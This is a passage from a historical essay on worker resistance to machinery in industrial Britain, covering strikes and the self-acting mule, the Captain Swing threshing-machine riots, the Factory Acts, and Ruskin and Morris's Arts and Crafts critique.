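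Labour scarcity is harder to rule out. When workers are hard to replace, they can strike at less risk, and their employers have more use for machines. *Fighting for Growth*, a study of industrialising England, found that employers adopted more labour-saving machines where the armed forces recruited heavily. Controlling for wages would account for such scarcity only if wages responded to it quickly. Aurich and Dittmar also lack wage figures for some years and assume that wages stayed the same in those years.

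The comparison before and after 1824 is also weak because it depends on a single industry. Anything else that changed in textiles in the mid-1820s could produce the same pattern. The repeal was at least not a response to textile invention, since its backers expected it to reduce strikes. But it was a smaller change than "legalisation" suggests. *The long view* (2023), a survey of three centuries of British strikes, finds that criminal sanctions lasted until 1875 and failed to stop most strikes. The margins of error in the wage regressions are also probably wider than those reported in the draft, because the regressions include so few industries.

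Patents are an imperfect measure of invention too. More than 40% of the inventors Meisenzahl and Mokyr studied in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* never patented anything. Some of the extra patents may also have covered existing ideas that became easier to sell during a strike. Aurich and Dittmar partly address this problem by grading patents on how often later reference works mention them. After 1824, textile strikes were associated with more patents in the top quarter, so the extra inventions were not all trivial. They found no link between strikes and patents in the top 5%, which presumably includes a machine as celebrated as Roberts's.

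Despite these problems, the study is evidence that the self-acting mule was not an isolated case. Strikes probably prompted some textile invention, though the study's exact percentages deserve little confidence.

### Which jobs the inventions affected

Aurich and Dittmar also matched 1,663 patents to 38 textile jobs. Workers in 13 of these jobs had shown some union activity before 1824. After 1824 patents rose for both these jobs and the other 25, but they rose much faster for the other 25, especially in years with many strikes. The difference was clear by the 1830s.

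The natural interpretation is that employers wanted technology they could run with workers who were less likely to organise, but few patents from the period indicate whether an invention affecting carding, for example, would make carders more useful or replace them. The self-acting mule doesn't fit this interpretation easily, because it targeted spinning, a unionised job. The draft mentions separate evidence that strikes in a particular job led to inventions aimed at that job. Both patterns can hold if employers aimed inventions at strikers' jobs while building up production elsewhere, but the patent counts can't confirm that they did.

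### From spinner to minder

Hand-mule spinners' wages fell after the self-acting mule was invented. Few mills had one in the 1820s, so any early fall must have had another cause, perhaps owners' threats to buy one. Later falls match the machine's spread more closely. Average pay in the cotton jobs that existed before 1824 dropped modestly at first, then sharply after 1834, as sales of the improved mule picked up. Jobs first recorded after 1824, including work on the self-acting mule, paid around 10 shillings a week, about half the average in the older jobs. Many of the new jobs went to children and adolescents, and nobody knows how many people worked in each job.

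*Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning* analyses business records from fourteen firms and finds that the self-acting mule raised productivity mainly in coarser yarn. In November 1825 a newspaper had predicted that the machine would spin finer yarn than any hand spinner could. Hand spinners of fine yarn were presumably safer from replacement for longer.

The owners did not get rid of the skilled man either. William Lazonick found in *Industrial relations and technical change* (1979) that British spinners kept much of their position by becoming "minders" of the new machine. Belper North Mill's *Spinning A Revolution*, a museum account, describes the minder as a supervisor who removed full packages of yarn, replaced empty bobbins and saw that broken threads were mended. Self-acting mules also needed more help from child piecers and scavengers than hand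 mules did, and someone had to direct the children. A minder worked a pair of mules with two boys to help him, whereas Smiles had written that the machine needed only a few boys and girls to watch it.

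## The Captain Swing riots and the threshing machine

Farm labourers in southern England were easier to replace than mule spinners, and striking gave them little power over farmers. In 1830 they began breaking machines, across a far wider area than the Luddites had. Their best-known target was the threshing machine, which took away much of their winter work. There is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots. It is harder to tell how much the riots discouraged farmers from using the machines, although farmers in many southern districts made little use of them for the next ten years.

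### Threshing by hand and by machine

Threshing separates grain from straw and husks. Before there were machines, men beat the harvested crop on a barn floor with a flail, a long handle with a shorter stick hinged to its end. The work was hard and dusty, but it lasted through the winter, when farms had few other jobs. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) reports that threshing provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. It quotes a landowner from Canterbury whose parish had 23 barns, no machines, and enough threshing to employ at least fifteen men until May.

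Andrew Meikle of East Lothian in Scotland built the first effective threshing machine in 1786. Macdonald's *The Progress of the Early Threshing Machine* describes two small rollers that drew in the stalks and a fast-turning drum fitted with beaters that knocked out the grain. Horses walking in a circle usually supplied the power. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. Farmers could run it with women and boys, so it created no skilled job like the spinning minder's.

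Collins reports in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* that by 1815 most large grain farms in northern England and southern Scotland had a threshing mill. Labour was scarce and expensive there, but not in the south, where a man who lost his threshing work often had only poor relief from his parish to live on. Collins writes that labourers preferred slow work at low wages because it lasted longer, not because they had any special affection for the flail.

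Caprettini and Voth put winter unemployment in 1834 at 7.6% where threshing machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. Their table gives an average of 12.8% for that winter, so the first two figures probably measure how much unemployment rose between summer and winter.

### The course of the riots

Labourers had attacked threshing machines before the Swing riots. In March 1822 they destroyed or dismantled at least 20 in four days near Diss in Norfolk, according to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. At Ditchingham that year, a farmer bribed men to break a machine. Small farmers could seldom afford one and had to compete with large farmers who could.

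The first attack of 1830 came on 24 August at Wingmore, a hamlet in the Elham Valley in east Kent. The gang of 23 or 24 men included artisans and small farmers as well as labourers. They had warned local farmers to stop using their machines and spared those who agreed. The court could have transported the men for seven years but, fearing reprisals, sentenced them to four days in gaol. Workers elsewhere took the light sentence as a vindication, and the protests spread. In October two people near Dover received threatening letters signed "Swing", and the movement's imaginary leader became known as Captain Swing.

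The demands varied by place. Crowds in the Weald, the wooded country of Kent and Sussex, mostly wanted higher wages and more generous poor relief. Small farmers offered to support them in return for help against tithes, the payments farmers owed to the clergy. Machine breaking was more important in Hampshire, Berkshire and Wiltshire, where most of the collective protests began and ended within about a week in late November. Gangs there often asked farmers to pay them for the "work" of breaking the machines. They also attacked machine-making works at Fordingbridge and Upper Clatford.

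Hobsbawm and the historian George Rudé listed 1,475 incidents in their book *Captain Swing* (1969). As Randall recounts in *Captain Swing* (2009), a retrospect on that book, local historians later raised the total to 3,283. More than half of the added incidents were fires, and the number of threshing machines recorded as broken rose only from 390 to 539. Using data from this later project, Caprettini and Voth count more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties between 1830 and 1832, including attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Most of the incidents they study were therefore other kinds of protest, although the riots are famous for machine breaking.

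Troops and special constables put the riots down. Caprettini and Voth report 252 death sentences. Griffin counts 227 at the special courts the government set up for five counties, so the higher figure probably includes other courts. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia.

### Machines as a cause of the riots

Historians had long blamed the riots on threshing machines, but also on enclosure, poor relief, bad weather and news of revolution in France and Belgium. To isolate the effect of the machines, Caprettini and Voth needed to know where the machines were. They searched 60 regional newspapers published between January 1800 and July 1830 and found 549 relevant advertisements, some for farms that came with a threshing machine and others from manufacturers listing their customers. They added the machines mentioned in the Board of Agriculture's county surveys,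 then matched the locations to the riots across 9,674 parishes.

Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded threshing machine and 13.6% of parishes without one. Caprettini and Voth adjusted for population density, farm employment, the ratio of men to women, region, and distance from Elham and from the nearest newspaper. Each recorded machine was still associated with 0.35 more incidents, compared with an average of 0.31 incidents per parish.

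This correlation could be misleading. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, so the correlation would understate how much the machines provoked riots. Something else might have encouraged both machines and riots. The records also miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had published advertisements mentioning one.

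Caprettini and Voth therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a place gets a machine but has no other connection with riots. They chose heavy clay soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soils, so clay parishes had less use for machines. Riots could not change a parish's soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, any difference in riots between clay parishes and others must be due to machines.

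With the other differences held constant, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.4 extra riots per machine, or 6.6 after adjusting for region.

The new estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is more than sixteen times the simple estimate. Caprettini and Voth attribute the gap to problems that lower the simple estimate, especially machines missing from the records. But missing machines can also inflate the new estimate. If the records include only about one machine in nine, as the 320 attacked parishes suggest, then clay soil reduced the number of machines by about nine times as much as the calculation assumes, and each machine would account for about 0.7 riots. The new estimate also seems to predict too many riots overall, since multiplying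 it by the average number of recorded machines gives 0.39 riots per parish, more than actually happened. The margin of error is wide enough to cover this, but the study is much better evidence that machines caused riots than of how many each one caused.

The method also assumes that soil affected the riots only through threshing machines. Clay parishes resembled other parishes in population density, occupations and spending on poor relief, and in their levels of unrest before 1830. This makes the assumption more plausible, though wheat-growing parishes could still have differed in some way that mattered only in a year as bad as 1830.

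The link between threshing machines and riots was weaker where labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing centres, it was about a third as strong as in the more distant half. Labourers near a growing town could leave for work there. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep cows or sheep. The soil method was too imprecise to use on half the parishes at a time, so these comparisons rest on simple correlations, and Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive. They fit what happened in the north, where threshing machines were most common but, as Macdonald points out, there were no riots.

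Macdonald thought the threshing machine was a focus for discontent more than a major cause of it. Caprettini and Voth's results make that view harder to maintain, but Griffin notes that many districts had used the machines for decades without collective protest. West Sussex got its first one nearly 40 years before the riots. Threshing machines therefore explain where people rioted better than why they rioted in 1830.

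### Whether the riots kept machines out

Caprettini and Voth do not measure the effect of the riots on machines. Their machine records stop in July 1830, a month before the attack at Wingmore.

Hobsbawm and Rudé had claimed that the effect was large. In a passage that Randall quotes, they wrote that threshing machines "did not return on the old scale" and called the labourers' machine breaking the most effective of the century.

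Griffin largely agrees. Many farmers tried to repair or replace their machines and suffered arson in the following months and years. The machines did not return to general use in many districts until the start of the 1840s. Griffin calls this delay arguably the riots' greatest success, since employers often cut wages soon after raising them under pressure.

Labourers kept up the threat after the trials. In *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?* (2009), Griffin challenges Hobsbawm and Rudé's view that harsh sentences ended the movement, and finds nearly eleven times as many fires in the south-east in 1831 as they had listed. At Fareham in February 1831, someone burned the property of a farmer named Godwin, who had long since stopped using his threshing machine. At Barham in Kent, men broke a Mr Harvey's machine in July 1831, nine months after machine breakers first targeted him.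 Harvey had evidently gone back to machine threshing, or never given it up. Labourers in the region broke only one threshing machine in 1832 and 1833. Griffin attributes this to how few were left, though fear of punishment may also have contributed.

Collins writes that many farmers whose machines had not been broken put them aside to placate the labourers or on their landlords' instructions. Employers were still applying the lessons of 1830 in the 1860s. Many at first threshed only their wheat by machine and kept the flail for barley and other grain, to avoid displacing too many men at once. In the 1840s some tried hand-operated threshing machines, perhaps for the same reason. This seems to be the closest the riots came to influencing technical design, though these employers were choosing among existing kinds of machine.

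Macdonald offers the main rival explanation, that the machine had never been worth much in the south. Wages were low there, and a good four-horse machine cost £250 to £300 by 1815. Farmers also paid the local tax that funded poor relief, so they might end up supporting any threshers they laid off. Southern builders tried to make something cheaper, and inventors took out 21 patents for threshing machines between 1789 and 1817. Most of these cheap machines worked badly, and there were no new patents from 1818 to 1840. Macdonald adds that many southern farmers hardly seemed sorry to lose their machines in 1831.

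The timing of the patents is a problem for Hobsbawm and Rudé, because riots in 1830 cannot explain a loss of interest that began in 1818. But farmers may have kept buying machines after the patents stopped. Caprettini and Voth say that adoption sped up after 1810 as machines became cheaper and more reliable, and Griffin says that East Anglia had significantly more of them in 1822 than in 1816. Macdonald's other evidence is that rioters found only 390 machines to break in 21 counties. That figure is now known to be too low, and it leaves out machines that farmers dismantled before rioters arrived.

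The two explanations are compatible. A farmer who already owned a machine had little reason to scrap it, even if it saved him only a little each winter. Once a gang had smashed it, he had to decide whether to buy another and risk arson. In Northumberland, where labour was scarce, he would probably have bought one, but in Wiltshire labour was cheap enough that he could manage without. The riots may have worked as well as they did because the machines they removed were barely profitable.

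The machines' return also suggests that the labour market mattered a great deal. Collins finds that they spread faster after 1835 as farms needed more labour, and that from 1850 growing migration out of the countryside became more important. Winter unemployment fell in much of the south and east in the late 1830s. In five Norfolk poor-law districts, the number of able-bodied men on relief fell by 20% between 1835 and 1840. The machine also improved when Ransomes produced the first portable steam thresher in 1841, which could travel between farms so that many farmers shared its cost. Macdonald sees this as solving the problem of expense in the south. By the 1880s machines threshed nearly all the grain grown in Britain.

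The riots therefore probably delayed machine threshing in parts of the south by some years. Ten years is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because low wages would have slowed adoption for part of that time anyway. Ten years would still have been a long time for labourers who depended on threshing to get through the winter. A parish-by-parish count of machines after 1830, like Caprettini and Voth's for earlier years, would narrow the range.

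### The Reform Act of 1832

The riots may also have helped change who could vote. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more people the vote and gave growing towns seats in Parliament. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck studied the political consequences of the riots, using the same incident data as Caprettini and Voth. Caprettini and Voth cite the paper for the conclusion that the riots led to a period of institutional reform.

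Some of those involved had political aims. One Elham machine breaker reportedly said they would deal with the parsons next year and make war on the statesmen the year after. In Maidstone, radicals led wage protests under the French tricolour. But as Griffin describes, Britain was already in a crisis over parliamentary reform, with a new king, a general election and a prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, whose hold on power was weak. The revolution in France had also frightened the propertied classes. The riots added to that fear but were far from its only source. The Act also did little for the rioters, since most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

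## The factory movement and the laws on hours, children and machine guards

In August 1833 the first Parliament elected under the Reform Act limited children's hours in textile mills and created paid inspectors to enforce the limits. Few mill workers could vote, but they had spent three years campaigning for a ten-hour day, in alliance with Tory gentlemen, clergymen and some of their own employers. Most of the workers accepted the machines but objected to the hours they had to work on them. They eventually got a shorter day by law. It is less clear whether they also reduced child labour or changed the machines.

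### Who joined the campaign

Writers had attacked the mills before any large movement existed. The poet Robert Southey deplored Manchester's child labour in *Letters from England* (1807), and in *Signs of the Times* (1829) Thomas Carlyle complained that men had "grown mechanical in head and in heart". Samuel Taylor Coleridge drew up circulars supporting a factory bill, as Hutchins and Harrison (1911) note in *A History of Factory Legislation*. These writers may have made educated readers more open to reform, but they seem to have had little influence on the later Acts' contents.

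The popular campaign began in September 1830, when the manufacturer John Wood told his guest Richard Oastler that factory children were worse off than slaves. Oastler, a Tory who managed a Yorkshire estate and opposed slavery in the West Indies, began writing furious letters to the newspapers about "Yorkshire Slavery". In Bradford, children were working thirteen hours a day with a half-hour break. One defender of the mills admitted that Oastler had the hours right but said the work was light and kept children from becoming vagabonds.

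Mill workers organised in short-time committees, which one newspaper described as a mixture of socialists, Chartists and extreme Tories. Their first spokesman in Parliament, Michael Sadler, was a Tory. After he lost his seat in 1832, the committees turned to Lord Ashley, an evangelical Tory who later became Lord Shaftesbury. *The Ten Hours Act and its Supporters* (Gash, 1973) reports that many bishops came to the House of Lords to back the ten-hours bill of 1847.

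The workers openly hoped that a limit on children's hours would limit their own. A mule spinner could not work without his child piecers, so if they went home after ten hours, he would have to stop too. Asking for this directly would have meant arguing with MPs who believed that grown men were free to make their own bargains. A Leeds meeting in 1831 also hoped that shorter hours would create jobs for unemployed men. In 1841 a delegation asked ministers to withdraw women from the factories gradually.

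Tufnell, a government investigator, reported that none of the witnesses he heard in favour of the ten-hours bill supported it out of concern for children. But the short-time committees were boycotting his inquiry, so his witnesses were not a fair sample.

Some mill owners wanted a law because competition kept them from shortening the day on their own. The physician Charles Turner Thackrah described how one manufacturer with urgent orders cut five minutes from the dinner hour, other mills copied him, and five minutes became ten. Soon no owner could restore the full hour without losing money. Larger firms also wanted to stop small rivals from running longer than they did.

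### The limits in the Acts

The *Factory Act 1802* protected only apprentices, many of them pauper children whom parishes had sent to the mills. Later Acts covered more workers and shortened the working day. The limits below exclude mealtimes.

| Act | Mills covered | Minimum age | Longest working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Cotton and woollen | None | Apprentices: 12 hours |
| 1819 | Cotton | 9 | Under 16: 12 hours |
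| 1833 | Most powered textile mills | 9, except in silk | Under 13: 9 hours (48 a week); 13 to 17: 12 hours (69 a week) |
| 1844 | Most powered textile mills | 8 | Under 13: usually 6½ hours; 13 to 17 and all women: 12 hours |
| 1847 | Most powered textile mills | 8 | 13 to 17 and all women: 10 hours (58 a week) from May 1848 |

UK Parliament gives the 1833 limit for younger children as eight hours a day, while The National Archives gives it as nine. The discrepancy probably comes from the *Factories Act 1833* itself, where the section heading gives eight hours and the enacted text gives nine. Eight was the average over a six-day week of 48 hours. The limit applied at first to children under eleven and did not cover twelve-year-olds until 1836. Silk mills could work children under thirteen for ten hours a day.

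The 1833 Act also required two hours of school a day for these children. In 1844 Parliament raised this to three hours. It also let mills employ a child for ten hours on three alternate days, with five hours of school on the days between. Children on either arrangement became known as half-timers.

### Inspectors and relays

Almost no one enforced the early Acts. The 1802 Act required local magistrates to appoint unpaid visitors, but according to the 1833 Act this had not been done properly. Parliament also offered informers half of any fine. But only people who worked in a mill could see what went on inside, and a worker who gave evidence against his employer could not find another job in the district. Many workers did not want to inform anyway, because they hired child helpers themselves or lived partly on their own children's wages.

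The 1833 Act created four inspectors for the whole United Kingdom. They could enter any mill while it was running, question anyone in it under oath, make binding rules, and convict offenders themselves. Hutchins and Harrison call this the turning point of factory legislation. The ten-hours campaigners could take little credit for the inspectors. Manufacturers had suggested them, and the campaigners ridiculed the idea because they expected government appointees to side with the mill owners. The campaigners had wanted heavier penalties instead, including prison for a third offence.

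The inspectors first struggled to establish children's ages. England did not register births until 1837, so the Act relied on a doctor to certify that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. Dentists and cow-doctors also issued certificates, and one Glasgow boy went from doctor to doctor collecting certificates, which he sold for a shilling or two each. The Manchester inspector began choosing the doctors himself, at first without the Home Secretary's approval. The *Factories Act 1844* gave every inspector that power but removed their powers to act as magistrates and make general rules.

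Relays were harder to stop. The government had expected mills to employ two sets of children, one for each half of the day. Some owners instead gave individual children breaks at odd times and called them back later, to keep the adults working all day. *Factory Acts*, an encyclopaedia article, calls this the "false relay" system. Lit windows showed when a mill was running late, but an inspector could not follow each child through the day. Campaigners therefore wanted the law to require mills to stop their engines outside fixed hours. Some master spinners agreed that nothing else would work, but Parliament never passed such a rule.

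The 1844 Act tried to end false relays by counting everyone's hours from the time the first child or young person started work. But the factory inspector R. W. Cooke-Taylor, in an extract published by Spartacus Educational, pointed out that the law still allowed those hours to be worked at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. When the ten-hour limit came into force, owners brought relays back, and in 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled that they were legal.

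Later that year Parliament settled the dispute with a compromise. Women and young people could work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals. That closed the gap in the law but lengthened their day to ten and a half hours. The new Act left out children, so mills could still use them in relays to help the men after the women went home. Parliament corrected this in 1853. Cunningham writes in *The Industrial Revolution* that the ten-and-a-half-hour day soon became customary for men too, which was close to what the spinners had wanted.

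### How much the campaign achieved

The campaign's influence is easiest to see in 1836, when the government tried to remove the limit on twelve-year-olds' working hours, just as it was coming into force, so that they could work a full day. Campaigners held crowded meetings and sent petitions, including one from Manchester with 33,000 signatures. The government won the vote by only two and withdrew the bill, which would very likely have passed without the agitation.

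The campaign also affected the timing of the 1833 Act. Poulett Thomson, the minister who helped to carry it through, called it "an evil forced upon the Government". Without the campaign, a factory law would probably have come later, though Polanyi may be right that Britain would have passed one eventually.

The Ten Hours Act of 1847 had more help from events. In March 1844 the House of Commons had voted for a ten-hour day by a majority of nine, then reversed itself within two weeks by a majority of three. When the bill passed in 1847, *The Times* wrote that few MPs had changed their minds. But trade was so bad that many mills could not find ten hours' work a day, so the owners could hardly argue that the country needed twelve. The factory question had also become part of the quarrel between landowners and manufacturers over the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain, and each side accused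 the other of being generous at someone else's expense.

The slump helped the Act to pass, but it does not explain why hours stayed short once trade recovered. The owners who organised relays plainly wanted to run their mills for longer, so the law must have been restricting them. Their use of relays is better evidence that the Act had an effect than the fact that it passed.

### Senior's "last hour"

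Most economists opposed the ten-hour day. Nassau Senior made the best-known objection in his *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837). He described a mill that ran for eleven and a half hours a day, or 23 half-hours, spent £100,000 a year and sold its goods for £115,000. Each half-hour therefore accounted for £5,000 of annual sales. By Senior's reckoning, the first twenty half-hours only recovered the £100,000, the next covered wear on the building and machinery, and the last two produced the whole net profit of £10,000. He concluded that closing the mill an hour earlier would eliminate the profit.

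Senior overlooked that a mill running for less time also buys less cotton and pays less in piece-rate wages. If the whole £100,000 in costs rose and fell with output, losing an hour would cut sales by £10,000 and costs by about £8,700, so profit would fall by about £1,300. The true loss would be larger, because some costs are fixed, but still far less than Senior claimed.

He also assumed that people produced the same amount in every hour. Robert Owen had told a parliamentary committee otherwise twenty years earlier. After Owen shortened the day at his mill to ten and three-quarter hours, workers paid closer attention, broke fewer threads and wasted less time. He expected his yarn to be as cheap by the end of the year as it had been when the day was an hour longer. Karl Marx reports in *Capital* that Robert Gardner cut the day at his two Preston mills from twelve hours to eleven in 1844,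 and that over the next year they produced as much as before at the same cost. Both men ran large mills and chose to shorten the day, so less capable owners might have done worse.

The 1847 Act did not bring the ruin that Senior predicted. British mills used about 600 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the mid-1840s and more than a billion in 1860. But that growth came partly from new mills and expanding world trade, and it might have been faster with a longer working day.

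### Whether the Acts reduced child labour

Historians disagree about when and why child labour declined. Clark Nardinelli argues that it was already falling early in the nineteenth century, as machines improved and adult wages rose. On this view, the Acts had little to do with it. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle finds one part of this argument fairly convincing, that fines were too small and enforcement too weak to outweigh what children earned for their families and employers.

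The inspectors' returns, which Tuttle cites from an earlier historian, show that the share of children under thirteen in the workforce fell from 13.4% in 1835 to 4.7% in 1838. It stayed low until 1850 but rose to 10.4% by 1869.

The sudden drop looks like an effect of the 1833 Act. It came just as the nine-hour limit reached eleven- and twelve-year-olds, and neither wages nor machines changed that fast. Witnesses before a parliamentary committee in 1838 said that mills were competing for children old enough to work a full day, whose pay had risen from 2s. 2d. to 4s. 8d. a week. Owners who ignored the law would have had no reason to pay so much more for older children. But some of the drop probably reflects false ages, because the Act gave everyone a reason to pass off an eleven-year-old as thirteen.

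For nearly twenty years after 1850, mills legally employed a growing share of children, which supports Nardinelli on the longer trend. The 1844 Act may even have encouraged this rise, since it lowered the minimum age to eight and made half-timers easier to fit into the working day.

Jane Humphries disputes that child labour declined early. She found in working people's autobiographies that child labour became more intense during the central decades of the Industrial Revolution. People born in that period started work before the age of ten, on average. Her evidence covers farms and workshops as well as mills, and the Acts did not apply to most of these workplaces. It therefore weakens the claim that industrial growth was already ending child labour, but is less useful for judging what the Acts did in textile mills.

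*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) shows that the census missed many working children. The study took the names of half-timers from school attendance registers at two cotton firms, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire. It then looked the children up in the census of March 1851, using age certificates that gave their parents' names and where they lived.

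You and Tertzakian found 184 of the 208 children in the census, which listed only 116 of them as working in cotton. It listed nearly all the others as schoolchildren, although they spent twice as long in the mill each day as in school. You and Tertzakian conclude that the census missed about a third of factory workers under thirteen. They argue that neither new technology nor the early Acts reduced child labour quickly. Quarry Bank installed power looms in 1836 and self-acting mules in 1838, but still employed children in the 1850s.

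This is strong evidence of a gap in the census, because children's school records were independent of what parents told the census-taker. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because both firms were unusually large and had always relied on children, and correcting one year's figures raises that year's total without showing whether the numbers were rising or falling over time. The correction doesn't affect the inspectors' returns, which did not come from the census.

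In the census, the number of textile and dyeing workers under fifteen fell from about 198,000 in 1871 to 141,500 in 1881. Adult wages were rising, but the law was changing too. Parliament began to make school compulsory in the 1870s, and the *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* banned the employment of children under ten. Tuttle thinks the school laws came too late to have mattered. They can't explain any decline before 1870, but they could explain part of the fall over the next ten years.

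### Guards and faster machines

The 1844 Act was the first of these laws to require guards on machinery. Earlier ones had set building requirements only for simple features such as windows. In a typical mill, the engine turned long iron shafts near the ceiling, and belts ran down from them to the machines. A loose sleeve or neckerchief could catch on a shaft and pull a worker round at a hundred turns a minute. The Act required owners to fence dangerous machinery securely, including flywheels, shafts and pulleys. It also banned children and young people from cleaning machinery in motion. UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* describes it as in effect Britain's first health and safety act.

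In practice, inspectors let owners leave shafts uncovered if they were more than seven feet above the floor. Supporters of stricter enforcement counted 106 deaths and 142 lost or damaged hands and arms in factory accidents over three years in the early 1850s. Shafts well above seven feet caused some of the worst accidents, often when someone was fitting a belt.

In January 1854 the inspectors announced that they would enforce the whole law. Mill owners met in Manchester and sent a delegation to the Home Secretary. They argued that covering the high shafts was expensive, unnecessary and likely to start fires. The Home Office suspended the order in March and suggested cheaper precautions, which few owners took. It reinstated the order in January 1855, and the owners then formed the National Association of Factory Occupiers.

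In 1856 a court ruled that even the high shafts needed fencing. The Association then persuaded Parliament to pass a law reversing the ruling, as *Factory Acts* recounts. Owners now had to fence shafts only where women, young people or children were likely to touch them. The duty to fence therefore changed some of the machinery near the floor, but employers kept much of the overhead machinery as it was. Nobody seems to have compared accident rates before and after 1844, and the two sides counted different accidents. One pamphlet supporting the employers included only people caught directly by a shaft.

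Shorter hours may have affected design in another way. Marx argued in *Capital* that once owners could no longer lengthen the day, they ran machines faster and gave each worker more of them to tend. He cited a factory inspector's figures for spindle speeds, which rose between 1839 and 1862 from 4,500 to 5,000 turns a minute (11%) on a common type of spinning frame and from 5,000 to 6,000 (20%) on mules. A mill that cut its day from twelve hours to ten and a half would have needed about 14% more output per hour to produce the same amount, so these increases are roughly the size needed to make up for the shorter day.

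Machinery was speeding up before there was any effective limit on hours, which weakens Marx's argument. He quotes Lord Ashley's estimate that a worker following a pair of spinning mules walked eight miles in a twelve-hour day in 1815 and twenty miles in 1832. The short-time committees were complaining about faster machinery in 1841. Owners evidently had other reasons to speed up their machines, including competition and better engineering. Shorter hours gave them another reason, and the machines in Gardner's spinning rooms ran 2% faster after he cut the hours. His weaving sheds kept up their output with no change to the looms.

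## The Arts and Crafts movement and the design of manufactured goods

The Factory Acts shortened the working day but left the work as monotonous as before. The art critic John Ruskin thought the monotony harmed workers more than the long hours did. In the 1880s a loose group of British architects, designers and craft workers who shared his view formed the Arts and Crafts movement. They ran workshops to try to prove that people who enjoyed their work could make the things a household needs. The movement considerably influenced how factory goods looked, but it had very little effect on the working lives of the people who made them.

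### Ruskin and Morris on machines

Ruskin made his case in "The Nature of Gothic", a chapter of *The Stones of Venice* (1853) that appears in *Selections From the Works of John Ruskin*. He admired the clumsy goblins on medieval cathedrals because they showed that the masons had been free to invent. He argued that a man can learn to copy a given line perfectly, but will hesitate and make mistakes if he has to think about the line. An employer who wants precision must therefore do without the worker's thinking. "You must either make a tool of the creature, or a man of him," Ruskin wrote. He told readers that the flawless mouldings in their drawing rooms were signs of slavery.

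Ruskin objected more to the division of labour than to machinery. One of his examples is the glass bead, which workers made by chopping glass rods by hand all day, their hands trembling from the repetition. To end such work, he gave buyers three rules: not to buy unnecessary things made without any invention, not to demand an exact finish for its own sake, and not to encourage copies except to preserve a record of great works. The remedy depended on buyers accepting higher prices and less convenience for the sake of workers they did not know.

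William Morris, a designer and poet who had read Ruskin as a student, accepted Ruskin's diagnosis. He thought work was worth doing only if it offered the hope of rest, a useful product and pleasure in the work itself. But he came to doubt Ruskin's remedy. In *Art and its Producers* (1888), a lecture he gave after becoming a socialist, he argued that customers could not create the demand Ruskin wanted. He said that working people were too poor to buy anything but inferior goods and the rich bought luxuries they didn't need, so the whole system of production would have to change.

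Morris did not want to abolish machines. He said in the same lecture that he would do by machine some things then done by hand, and by hand some things then done by machine, and that the real enemy was "the great intangible machine of commercial tyranny". He thought automatic machinery had improved work in the largest industries, since tending a machine was better than being part of one. According to the Pall Mall Gazette's report *On Machinery* (1889), he would keep the railways until someone invented a better way to travel, though he would not run them through the prettiest part of Derbyshire.

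He was less accepting of machines in *The Revival of Handicraft*, also from 1888. He called machine production "altogether an evil" as a condition of life, but indispensable for the time being as a means of forcing better conditions. He thought it necessarily made things ugly. So Morris saw a role for machines in taking over drudgery in a future society, but he did not explain how to design a good machine-made object; others did that later. He also predicted that small schemes for reviving crafts could have only "a temporary and very limited success".

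### Morris & Co.

Morris's own scheme lasted longer than most. He founded a decorating firm with six partners in 1861 and took sole control in 1875, renaming it Morris & Co. *Business in the Creative Life of William Morris* (Harvey, Press and Maclean, 2020) rejects the old view that he was an artist who succeeded in trade by accident. By its figures, the firm's sales rose from £3,000 in 1868 to £140,000 in 1894, and its net profit from £200 to £9,750.

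Morris's firm had two kinds of customer. Aristocrats and industrialists ordered whole interiors, and by the later 1880s Morris was charging some of them five guineas for a visit in London and £20 for one elsewhere. Salaried professionals and owners of small businesses bought wallpaper, printed cotton, machine-made carpet and linoleum. The cheapest printed fabrics cost about 1s. 5d. a yard, and the most expensive silks cost 45s. a yard, more than a skilled London building worker earned in a week. Even ten yards of the cheapest print for curtains cost about 14s., roughly a farm labourer's weekly wage.

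At Merton Abbey in Surrey, where Morris began manufacturing on a larger scale in 1881, his workers used vegetable dyes, hand looms and wooden printing blocks. Outside firms made other lines, including the machine-made carpets. Jeffrey & Co. of Islington printed the first Morris wallpapers in 1862, according to Grace's Guide, and VisualArtsDB records that the arrangement lasted until 1927. Morris & Co.'s *About Us*, the present-day brand's history, dates the first six machine-printed wallpaper patterns to the early 1900s, after Morris's death.

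Making things by hand did not guarantee the freedom that Ruskin had in mind. The surroundings at Merton were pleasant, and Morris paid well for good work, but a block printer there invented nothing. The printer repeated a pattern that Morris or his assistant J. H. Dearle had drawn, and the general manager enforced the standard of the work.

The architect W. R. Lethaby passed on a story that Morris told the ironmaster Lowthian Bell, whose house he was decorating, that he spent his life "ministering to the swinish luxury of the rich". Morris didn't think that giving away his profits would help, because, as Harvey and colleagues recount, he wrote that it would only leave "a very small knot of working-people" somewhat better off.

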